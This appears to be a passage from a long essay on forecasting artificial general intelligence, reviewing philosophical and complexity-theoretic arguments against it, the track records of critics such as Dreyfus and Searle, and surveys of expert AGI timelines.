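2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. An emulation of it would be a human-level AI.

It follows that human-level AI will arrive before long unless something stops people from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build it. Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, so the third premise is close to true by definition. He deliberately sets Searle's objection aside, and points out that a system that acts with superhuman intelligence would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

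Chalmers suggests that the most important remaining objection may be to the first premise. If a non-physical mind affects the brain, as Descartes believed, a simulation of the brain alone might behave differently from a person. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this one. He adds that it might be possible to emulate even a non-physical influence, and that scientists know too little about the brain to settle the question.

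The second premise is weaker than it looks. He supports it partly by claiming that computers can simulate microscopic physics as closely as anyone likes. That might show that emulation is possible in principle, but simulating every particle in a brain would take far too much computation. A practical emulation needs a cut-off below which details don't matter, and researchers haven't yet shown that brains have one.

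The argument also leaves the date almost entirely open. By "before long", Chalmers means within centuries, which includes the neuroscientists' median of 2125 for a human emulation. He based his own dates on other evidence. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and put its chance before 2100 at somewhat over half. Although he saw no barrier in principle, he expected AGI later than most forecasters do now. He thought the main obstacle was software, and that every approach to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

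### How Dreyfus and Searle did as forecasters

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, assessed both critics by their predictions. Where a philosopher hadn't made an explicit prediction, they looked for the most reasonable falsifiable claim that the argument made or relied on.

"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" (2014) describes Dreyfus's 1965 paper as remarkably accurate about the difficulties ahead. Dreyfus expected the optimism of the time to fade, and his reasoning was often sound, especially about ambiguity in language. His main error was to push his conclusions too far, writing that computers might be near the limit of what they could do and that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines. By 2014, however, computers had beaten every human chess player, translated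 most texts understandably and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

For comparison, Armstrong and colleagues examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. The organisers included some of the leading experts in computing, and they expected ten people to make significant progress in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction. In 1965, people should have trusted the organisers over Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, but Dreyfus turned out to be more accurate. Armstrong and colleagues think the computer scientists should have considered more seriously that Dreyfus might be right, though they don't conclude that people should simply believe outsiders, who are usually mistaken.

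Searle's paper was harder to score because it sets no limit on performance. Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from it:

| Prediction | Their verdict in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Philosophical progress on the gap between symbols and meaning may help people design better AI | Correct |
| Symbolic AI will fail because its supporters credit simple programs with understanding they don't have | Correct |
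| A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only the mind's functions | Too early to judge |

The first verdict is too generous. Its evidence is the move away from symbolic AI, which shows that the old approach had failed but not that philosophy helped anyone find the new one. The second verdict is fair, although critics with no interest in the Chinese room also expected symbolic AI to fail.

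Events since 2014 count against the third prediction, which Armstrong and colleagues illustrated with two teams racing to pass the Turing test, one programming ordinary computers and the other building with brain-like parts. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 is a neural network, but it runs on ordinary digital chips, and Searle's reply about the water pipes applies to simulated neurons too. The comparison is uneven, though, because developers have put far more money into digital computers than into brain-like hardware.

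This track record can't show how reliable philosophers are in general. Armstrong and colleagues chose famous cases, and people tend to forget critics whose warnings proved wrong. The researchers also extracted Searle's predictions decades later, when they knew how symbolic AI had turned out.

### How much a forecast should change

These arguments are useful largely because they force forecasters to say what they are predicting. Two people who disagree about whether a machine could ever "really think" may find that they expect the same machine in the same year. Other disputes are fundamental enough that more data might not settle them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI may resemble what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, in which researchers don't yet agree on what counts as evidence.

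Arguments about performance can justify some probability that artificial general intelligence will never be built, but that probability should fall when machines do what the argument seemed to rule out. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a barrier exists. They give machines a 10 percent chance of learning unfamiliar games by 2026 if the barrier is real, and a 50 percent chance if it isn't. Once machines succeed, the chance that the barrier exists falls to (0.2 x 0.1) / (0.2 x 0.1 + 0.8 x 0.5), or about 5 percent. A critic who then claims that the barrier applies to some other ability should start from the lower figure.

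Philosophical arguments rarely give a reason to predict one year for AGI over another, but they can affect when it is built by changing what researchers work on. Armstrong and colleagues cite the historian Daniel Crevier, who thought that if Dreyfus had been less aggressive, AI researchers might have acted on some of his suggestions much earlier.

An argument can also widen the range of plausible dates. The physicist David Deutsch holds that nobody can build AI without a fundamentally new understanding of how knowledge works. A paper by Armstrong and colleagues distinguishes goals that people can reach through sustained effort from goals that need an unexpected idea, whose timing is much harder to predict. Its example of the second kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that nobody had proved when they wrote. If Deutsch is right, AGI needs such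 an idea too, and it could come next year or not for a century. AI systems have proved some long-standing conjectures since that paper, so forecasters can no longer assume that people would have to find the missing idea without AI's help.

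## Attempts to prove that human-level AI is out of reach

Dreyfus and Searle argued from how people think and what words mean. Other critics have tried to prove mathematically that machines can't match people, or that building one that does would take infeasibly long. A sound proof would matter more to a forecaster than any list of missing abilities, because no amount of money or computing power could overcome it. But a proof applies only to machines that fit its definitions, and the ones developers are building may not.

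### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to take any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic and construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F can't prove it. If F could prove G, it could also prove the opposite of G. Since F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true.

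The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and later Roger Penrose used this result to argue that minds aren't machines:

1. Suppose a machine can do all the mathematics that a particular person can do. It follows fixed rules, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine can't prove G.
3. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
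4. The person can therefore do some mathematics that the machine can't, which contradicts the first step.

Penrose then looked for a process in the brain that no computer could simulate, and suggested quantum effects in tiny tubes inside neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the brain's warmth would destroy such effects within about 10^-13 seconds, ten billion times faster than a neuron fires.

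The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that the third step assumes the person knows F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional too. Since F is supposed to cover all the mathematics the person can do, they would have to establish the consistency of their own reasoning to know that G is true. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, and people don't seem to have a better method. The logician Gottlob Frege thought the axioms of his system were basic truths of logic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

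Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so what matters is what they can see to be true in principle. Chalmers replied in 1995 that a reasoner's certainty of never reaching a false conclusion leads to a contradiction by itself, even without the assumption that the reasoner is a machine.

People have blind spots like the machine's. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. That is no reason to think he is less intelligent than they are. Even if the argument succeeded, it would have little effect on a forecast of AGI, because a machine could do nearly all the cognitive work people do without proving its own Gödel sentence.

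### What machine proofs change

If mathematical understanding isn't computation, as Penrose thought, we would expect computers to struggle with deep mathematics. That expectation failed in 2026. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, followed a day later. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, came in November. Armstrong and colleagues had used that problem as their example of an unpredictable discovery.

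Machine proofs in Lean don't affect Lucas and Penrose's logical argument. A Lean proof is a derivation from fixed axioms by fixed rules, and Lucas and Penrose always accepted that machines could produce those. But human mathematicians publish very little that can't be derived from standard axioms. If people do have an ability that goes beyond every formal system, they don't seem to need it to solve hard problems.

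### A theorem about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant, unlike Lucas and Penrose, that cognition is a form of computation and that a program with human abilities could exist. But they argue that nobody could find such a program in a feasible time by training on examples of human behaviour.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw error-free examples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Any learning method is allowed, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The finished program may not be larger than some limit K. The task, which they call *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program that meets this condition:

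chance that the program's behaviour suits the situation ≥ chance level + margin

The chance level is the share of all possible behaviours that would be suitable. The margin can shrink as n, the length of a situation's description, grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If a quarter of the behaviours are suitable, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n^2, a program that behaves suitably 25.01 percent of the time would pass. The engineer also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

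The proof is a *reduction*, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. The hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1 and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true.

A fast method for AI-by-Learning would also let you solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. You could run it on the labelled samples several times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best. If the best one clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would have to exist. If it didn't, then almost certainly no short program could do better than a coin toss.

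Hirahara (2022) had proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for solving an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

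Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call current systems "decoys" that must go wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They argue that building one ability at a time wouldn't help, because a fast way to build and join the parts would also be a fast way to build the whole.

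### Hard in the worst case

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the informal argument uses D for the distribution of human behaviour, while the proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. The theorem therefore rules out a method that learns *every* such distribution, which AGI doesn't require.

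To illustrate the problem, he replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof otherwise stays the same, so it would "prove" that no machine can learn to classify those photographs in a feasible time, yet AlexNet learnt to do it in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is a trivial task.

A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in the cases people actually meet. The logic problem SAT involves choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. SAT is NP-hard, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition involves at most two variables. To show that a particular SAT problem is hard, you have to examine that problem. Likewise, human behaviour has a lot of structure (chess players make legal moves, for example), which a learner with suitable built-in assumptions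 can exploit, as convolutional networks do with images.

A defender of the proof might look for hard cases within human behaviour, such as the complicated procedures people can carry out with pen and paper, including ones that scramble a message beyond recognition. Guerzhoy replies that the intermediate steps would then belong in the training data, and that programmers have probably already written code for any such procedure. He claims only that nobody has shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, but his objection defeats the proof in its present form.

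The size limit K is another problem for the argument. In Hirahara's hard cases, the data fit a simple rule that checks whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. A computer can find such a rule quickly by solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would do the same job. Recording which of the n input bits matter takes only about n bits, so these cases are hard only if the whole program has to be shorter than the description of one situation. Language models are far larger than their inputs. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and could read about 2,000 tokens at a time. Other proofs show that learning can be hard without a tight size limit, but they assume that certain codes are unbreakable.

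### Would the proof rule out human learning?

Children learn to behave like the people around them from far less data than Dr. Ingenia has. If the theorem showed that such learning was infeasible, it would also seem to show that children can't do it.

Van Rooij and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't imply that people can't think. It holds even if every human thought takes little computation, because the difficulty is in finding the program, not in running it. That leaves open how a brain got its program. Three of the same researchers had already questioned the obvious answer, that evolution supplied most of it. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examined three theories in which thinking is feasible because evolution designed the mind, and argued that this only moves the difficulty to evolution.

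A defender could add that evolution had no target and kept whatever worked, whereas an engineer has to match behaviour that already exists. This is a real difference, but a child learning a language also has to match other speakers. If children manage because they are born with helpful assumptions, the theorem doesn't rule out engineers finding helpful assumptions too. Besides, AGI doesn't have to match human behaviour. It only has to do jobs well, in whatever way works, which makes the engineer's position more like evolution's.

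### The refuted hypothesis

Any proof of this kind rests on an unproved assumption about which problems are hard, and one of the best-known, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, failed in 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables in each condition. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, cleverer methods could reduce the exponent to a fraction of n but never make it grow more slowly than n.

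In work released on 26 October 2026, OpenAI's AI found a method that solves 3-SAT in subexponential time, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the method came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that a Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

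Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis and can no longer rely on it. Hirahara mentions one by Rahul Ilango, about finding the smallest logical formula that computes a given function. The question of P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, is still open. A method can be faster than the hypothesis allows and still be too slow to be practical. For example, if a method took 2^√n steps for n variables, 10,000 variables would take 2^100 steps, or about 400 years at 10^20 steps a second.

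The refutation doesn't affect the theorem about learning, because that theorem doesn't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Hirahara's reduction makes random choices, so the theorem requires that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in NP. This assumption is slightly stronger than assuming that P and NP differ, and the refutation doesn't contradict it.

The refutation does weaken the inference from "intractable" to "astronomical". The remaining assumption implies only that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of n. Claims that it grows exponentially usually rested on the refuted hypothesis.

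### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued since 2022 that AGI is mathematically impossible for another reason. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) starts from the premise that a computer can only run mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the living body in its natural and social surroundings, and they hold that mathematics can model such systems only partially, so faster computers wouldn't help.

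Their formal argument uses the idea of *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their counterexample, from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies your money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once turns $100 into $90, and almost everyone who keeps playing ends up with next to nothing. The usual guarantees for machine learning depend on a system meeting the same distribution of cases in use as in training. If people and their surroundings keep changing in non-ergodic ways, good results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

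This is true, but people have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. So the brain, a physical system, copes with an unpredictable world without a complete model of it, and Landgrebe and Smith don't establish that every machine would need one.

They also reject the reply that a computer could simulate the brain's physics. They argue that nobody could measure the starting state of the brain's roughly 10^26 particles, and that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one of the many courses the brain might take. The measurement problem is serious for a particle-by-particle copy, though less so if brains have a level below which details don't matter. The second objection is weak, because a person's life is also only one course of events, and a working copy of one competent adult would be enough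 for human-level AI.

Part of Landgrebe and Smith's case concerns benchmarks. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Several models could also reproduce some reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad tests don't prove AGI impossible, but they predict that fresh tests will show machines failing on material absent from their training. The proofs of 2026 count against this prediction, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written, and so does Astra's success at unfamiliar games. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics and games have fixed rules, but that would limit their argument to conversation, management and other work in changing surroundings. The argument isn't a proof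 even for that kind of work, though it is a reason to expect slower progress there and to give some probability to a barrier.

### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a related argument about *affordances*, the things an object allows an organism to do. A screwdriver can turn screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. They argue that nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce them from a description of the screwdriver, because the uses depend on what an organism needs and what else is around. They say an algorithm works only within the categories its programmers gave it, while organisms find new uses because they have to keep themselves alive and so have goals of their own.

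The best reply is that a program can produce things that nobody has listed. No one can list every English sentence, but a short set of grammatical rules can generate endless new ones. Likewise, a language model can combine what it has learnt about shape, strength and leverage to suggest a use for a screwdriver in a situation its training text never described. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could object that this recombines categories that people have already found. But people also build new uses largely from familiar ideas, and nobody has shown where recombination stops being enough.

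A fairer test would give a machine objects invented after its training and see whether it finds uses for them by handling them. The games in ARC-AGI-3, which Astra plays well, are a simplified version of this test, because players have to discover what each control is for. But the designers set each game's goal, so success doesn't show that a machine can form its own goals. Most paid work wouldn't require this, because an employer supplies the goal.

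## What surveys show about experts in different fields

Surveys show surprisingly little difference between the dates that neuroscientists, philosophers and AI engineers give for AGI, even though these experts know different things about intelligence. However, few of the surveys were designed to compare fields.

### Which approaches experts favoured in 2012

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey that they ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited AI authors. The questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. It asked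 which research approaches "might contribute the most" to building one, and respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list of 17 answers, including these:

| Answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (programs that combine parts for memory, reasoning and so on) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that computational neuroscientists discover in the brain | 42.0% |
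| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods that are completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

The three most popular answers all involve studying or imitating the mind. Neural networks, huge datasets and faster hardware took the next three places, and the systems that have since come closest to the definition combine all three. AlexNet had won its image-recognition contest only weeks before the first invitations went out, so most respondents had had little time to see what this combination could do.

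The respondents weren't badly wrong, however. Only about 14 more people chose cognitive science than chose neural networks, which psychologists had helped to develop. Integrated architectures and brain emulation look like worse choices, since neither has contributed much to the leading systems. The groups also disagreed about emulation, which was chosen by 46 percent of the AGI conference group but by none of the most cited authors.

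The groups agreed much more closely about dates. For the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing, the philosophy and theory group gave a median of 2048, and both the Greek researchers and the most cited authors gave 2050. The AGI conference group gave an earlier median of 2040. Its members had already decided that general AI was worth pursuing, and they supplied 72 of the 170 responses, which helped lower the overall median to 2040.

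Müller and Bostrom also looked for a link between the approaches respondents favoured and the dates they gave, and found none worth reporting. For example, respondents who thought embodied systems mattered didn't tend to give later dates. Believing that AGI requires a body should in principle lead to a later forecast, but these respondents seem to have chosen their dates on other grounds.

The survey can't show what neuroscientists as a group expected. Its respondents included 107 computer scientists, 20 philosophers and 14 psychologists or cognitive scientists, but only three people from biology, physiology or neuroscience. The paper also gives predicted dates only for the four groups surveyed and doesn't break them down by discipline.

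In an older poll, 89 people at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting voted on when we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Half said it would take a century or more, or would never happen. They may well be right about the brain, but machines have since learnt to do a great deal of cognitive work without that understanding.

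### Whether current methods are enough

A report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) included a survey of 475 people. Two thirds worked mainly in universities, about a fifth were students, and the vast majority listed AI as a primary field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent thought scaling up existing AI systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question covered existing approaches in general, although the article's headline mentions only language models.

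This result is hard to turn into a date, because a respondent who expected the missing idea in two years could give the same answer as one who expected it in fifty. It is also unclear what counts as scaling. AI agents improved suddenly in late 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the best explanation he knows of is that developers used more data and computing power, together with reinforcement learning. Some of the 76 percent might call that scaling, while others might call it the new method they had in mind.

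Just over half of the AAAI respondents answered questions about reasoning. Of those who did, 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The models that proved open conjectures in 2026 are evidence against that estimate because they are neural networks, though they can use symbolic tools such as Lean.

The survey also gives some support to the view that AI researchers should study minds. Among those who answered questions about embodied AI, 80 percent agreed that it helps to learn about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy. But only 31 percent of the sample chose to answer those questions, so those who agreed make up about a quarter of all respondents.

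### A panel that repeats its questions

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, known as LEAP, which also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests.

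Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to a question about AGI, given in April and May 2026. For this question, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave a year, assuming that this would happen.

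The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would be built. Assuming that it was, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 x 0.5), so 2050 is not the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the second figure reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 / 0.8), which happens in about 2057 if that figure rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

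*Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the Forecasting Research Institute's four kinds of expert. In an earlier round, in August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, and similar answers from all categories of expert.

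Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Events given a 10 percent chance do sometimes happen, and some panellists gave low estimates because the prize rules require a two-year wait. But nine in ten experts had put the chance of a solution by 2027 at about 45 percent or less, so the result surprised experts across professions even though their forecasts had agreed.

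The same round covered weaknesses that cognitive scientists also study. Experts predicted what share of the panel would call each one a serious limitation of the best AI systems at the end of 2030. The median prediction was 55 percent for metacognition, which the panel grouped with continual learning, 50 percent each for embodiment and generalising to new situations, 30 percent for reasoning and 20 percent for long-term memory. Because these are predictions of colleagues' opinions, they don't give the probability that a limitation will remain. The figure for memory was low even though GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so most panellists evidently expected engineers to fix that weakness fairly easily.

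### Experts on digital minds

Philosophers and cognitive scientists are much better represented in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), but that survey was about consciousness. Its 67 participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system that is capable of subjective experience and has at least roughly as much capacity for wellbeing as a typical person.

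The median participant gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The median chance that someone will have created one was 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the systems most likely to be capable of experience, but that the first digital mind would probably come from machine learning.

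Most participants (89 percent) also thought it unlikely that digital minds would come before AGI. This fits the view that general intelligence doesn't require consciousness. But Caviola and Saad note that participants may simply have been confident that AGI is near and unsure about everything to do with subjective experience. They also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

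Specialist knowledge doesn't seem to change people's estimates much. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) put similar questions to AI researchers and members of the American public. The median year for a 50 percent chance was 2050 in both groups, the same as among the specialists.

None of these surveys gives separate AGI dates for neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and philosophers. The neuroscientists' median date of 2125 was for human brain emulation, not AGI, and many of them could expect AGI decades earlier without contradicting that answer.

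### Forecasters who compared machines with brains

Individual forecasters sometimes explain their reasons, which surveys mostly can't capture. In a December 2009 blog post, Shane Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his probability distribution. He was working at a computational neuroscience unit in London at the time and co-founded DeepMind a year later.

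Legg argued that supercomputers would soon have enough power and that the brain, as far as scientists understood it, looked like a sensible design for an AGI, with a system for learning from reward at its centre. He thought the cortex would be the hardest part to understand, and expected machine learning researchers to build something that did the same job before neuroscientists worked out how the cortex operates.

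He repeated the same dates at the end of 2011, and in 2023 he still gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. His most likely year passed without general agreement that AGI had arrived, but his forecast now looks far better than it did to most experts in 2009. We can't tell from one good forecast whether his reasoning about the brain made it good, since rapid growth in computing power and data would have suggested similar dates without that reasoning.

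In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. A few days later he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He had spent decades trying to find out how the brain learns, assuming that computer models would improve if they were made more like it. He now suspected that digital systems already had a better way of learning than the brain.

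One of his reasons was that thousands of identical copies of a network can each study different data and then combine the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains what any of them learnt. People can't do this because each brain's connections suit only its own neurons, so they have to share knowledge slowly through language. His other reason was that a language model with perhaps a trillion connections seemed to know far more facts than a person with about 100 trillion, which suggested that backpropagation stores more knowledge per connection than the brain's method does.

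The second comparison is weaker than the first, because a language model is also trained on vastly more text than a person reads, and a count of facts doesn't measure how well either learns from a few examples. The performance of Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model, also influenced him. He was impressed that it could explain why a joke was funny.

### Forecasters moved by performance

Most recent changes in views about when AGI could arrive have had little to do with research on the brain. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 much of the AI industry was discussing Dwarkesh Patel's interviews about what models lacked compared with people and animals. By December, programmers were giving AI agents whole projects. Karpathy, who had said in October that good agents would take a decade, wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any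 progress on the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning.

Patel later shortened his own estimate. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had progressed in mathematics. That progress is good evidence about AI research, because a computer can check much of that work, but weaker evidence about open-ended work in other fields.

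Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long expected slower progress, gave his forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate Patel published. He gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can predict the same test scores as people with earlier dates but think the scores reveal less about real work, so people like Erdil needn't expect lower scores. In the survey it analyses, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later, so accuracy over one year couldn't show whose long-range forecast to trust.

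### The current spread

| Forecaster | What they are predicting | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis (October 2026) | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website (February 2026) | AGI, defined by four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Erdil (November 2026) | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
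| AI researchers (2023 survey) | Machines that outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts (spring 2026) | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 50% by 2050 |
| AI researchers (2023 survey) | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |

The Metaculus figures come from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which reports that the website's median was once 50 years away. Estimates in the survey of AI researchers also changed quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that, in the year since the previous survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. A change that large in one year means the automation estimate was never very firm. The survey and the LEAP forecast also predate the mathematical results that persuaded Patel, so some respondents would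 probably give earlier dates now.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

People who find a survey's subject silly tend not to reply. Dreyfus refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, calling it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who hadn't replied and got three more responses, too few to show whether the majority who hadn't replied disagreed with those who had.

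The wording of a survey can affect the answers as much as respondents' opinions do. In the same survey, 35 percent of respondents chose "embodied systems" as a promising approach but only 4 percent chose "robotics", although most artificial embodied systems are robots. People also seem to favor round numbers. The most cited AI authors in 2013, the LEAP experts in 2026 and the participants in both surveys on digital minds all gave 2050 as their median year, for three different achievements.

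No survey has shown that people who know more about minds forecast AI progress better. Knowing more about AI hasn't been enough to make forecasts accurate either. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

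Researchers could test whether knowledge of minds improves AI forecasts by asking neuroscientists, psychologists, philosophers and AI engineers the same questions about the next year or two. They could ask how soon a model will learn a new job from a month's experience, or how well a model will perform if it is trained on only as many words as a child encounters. If people who study learning in brains and children predicted these results better than engineers did, forecasters would have a reason to give more weight to those researchers' estimates of when artificial general intelligence could be built.
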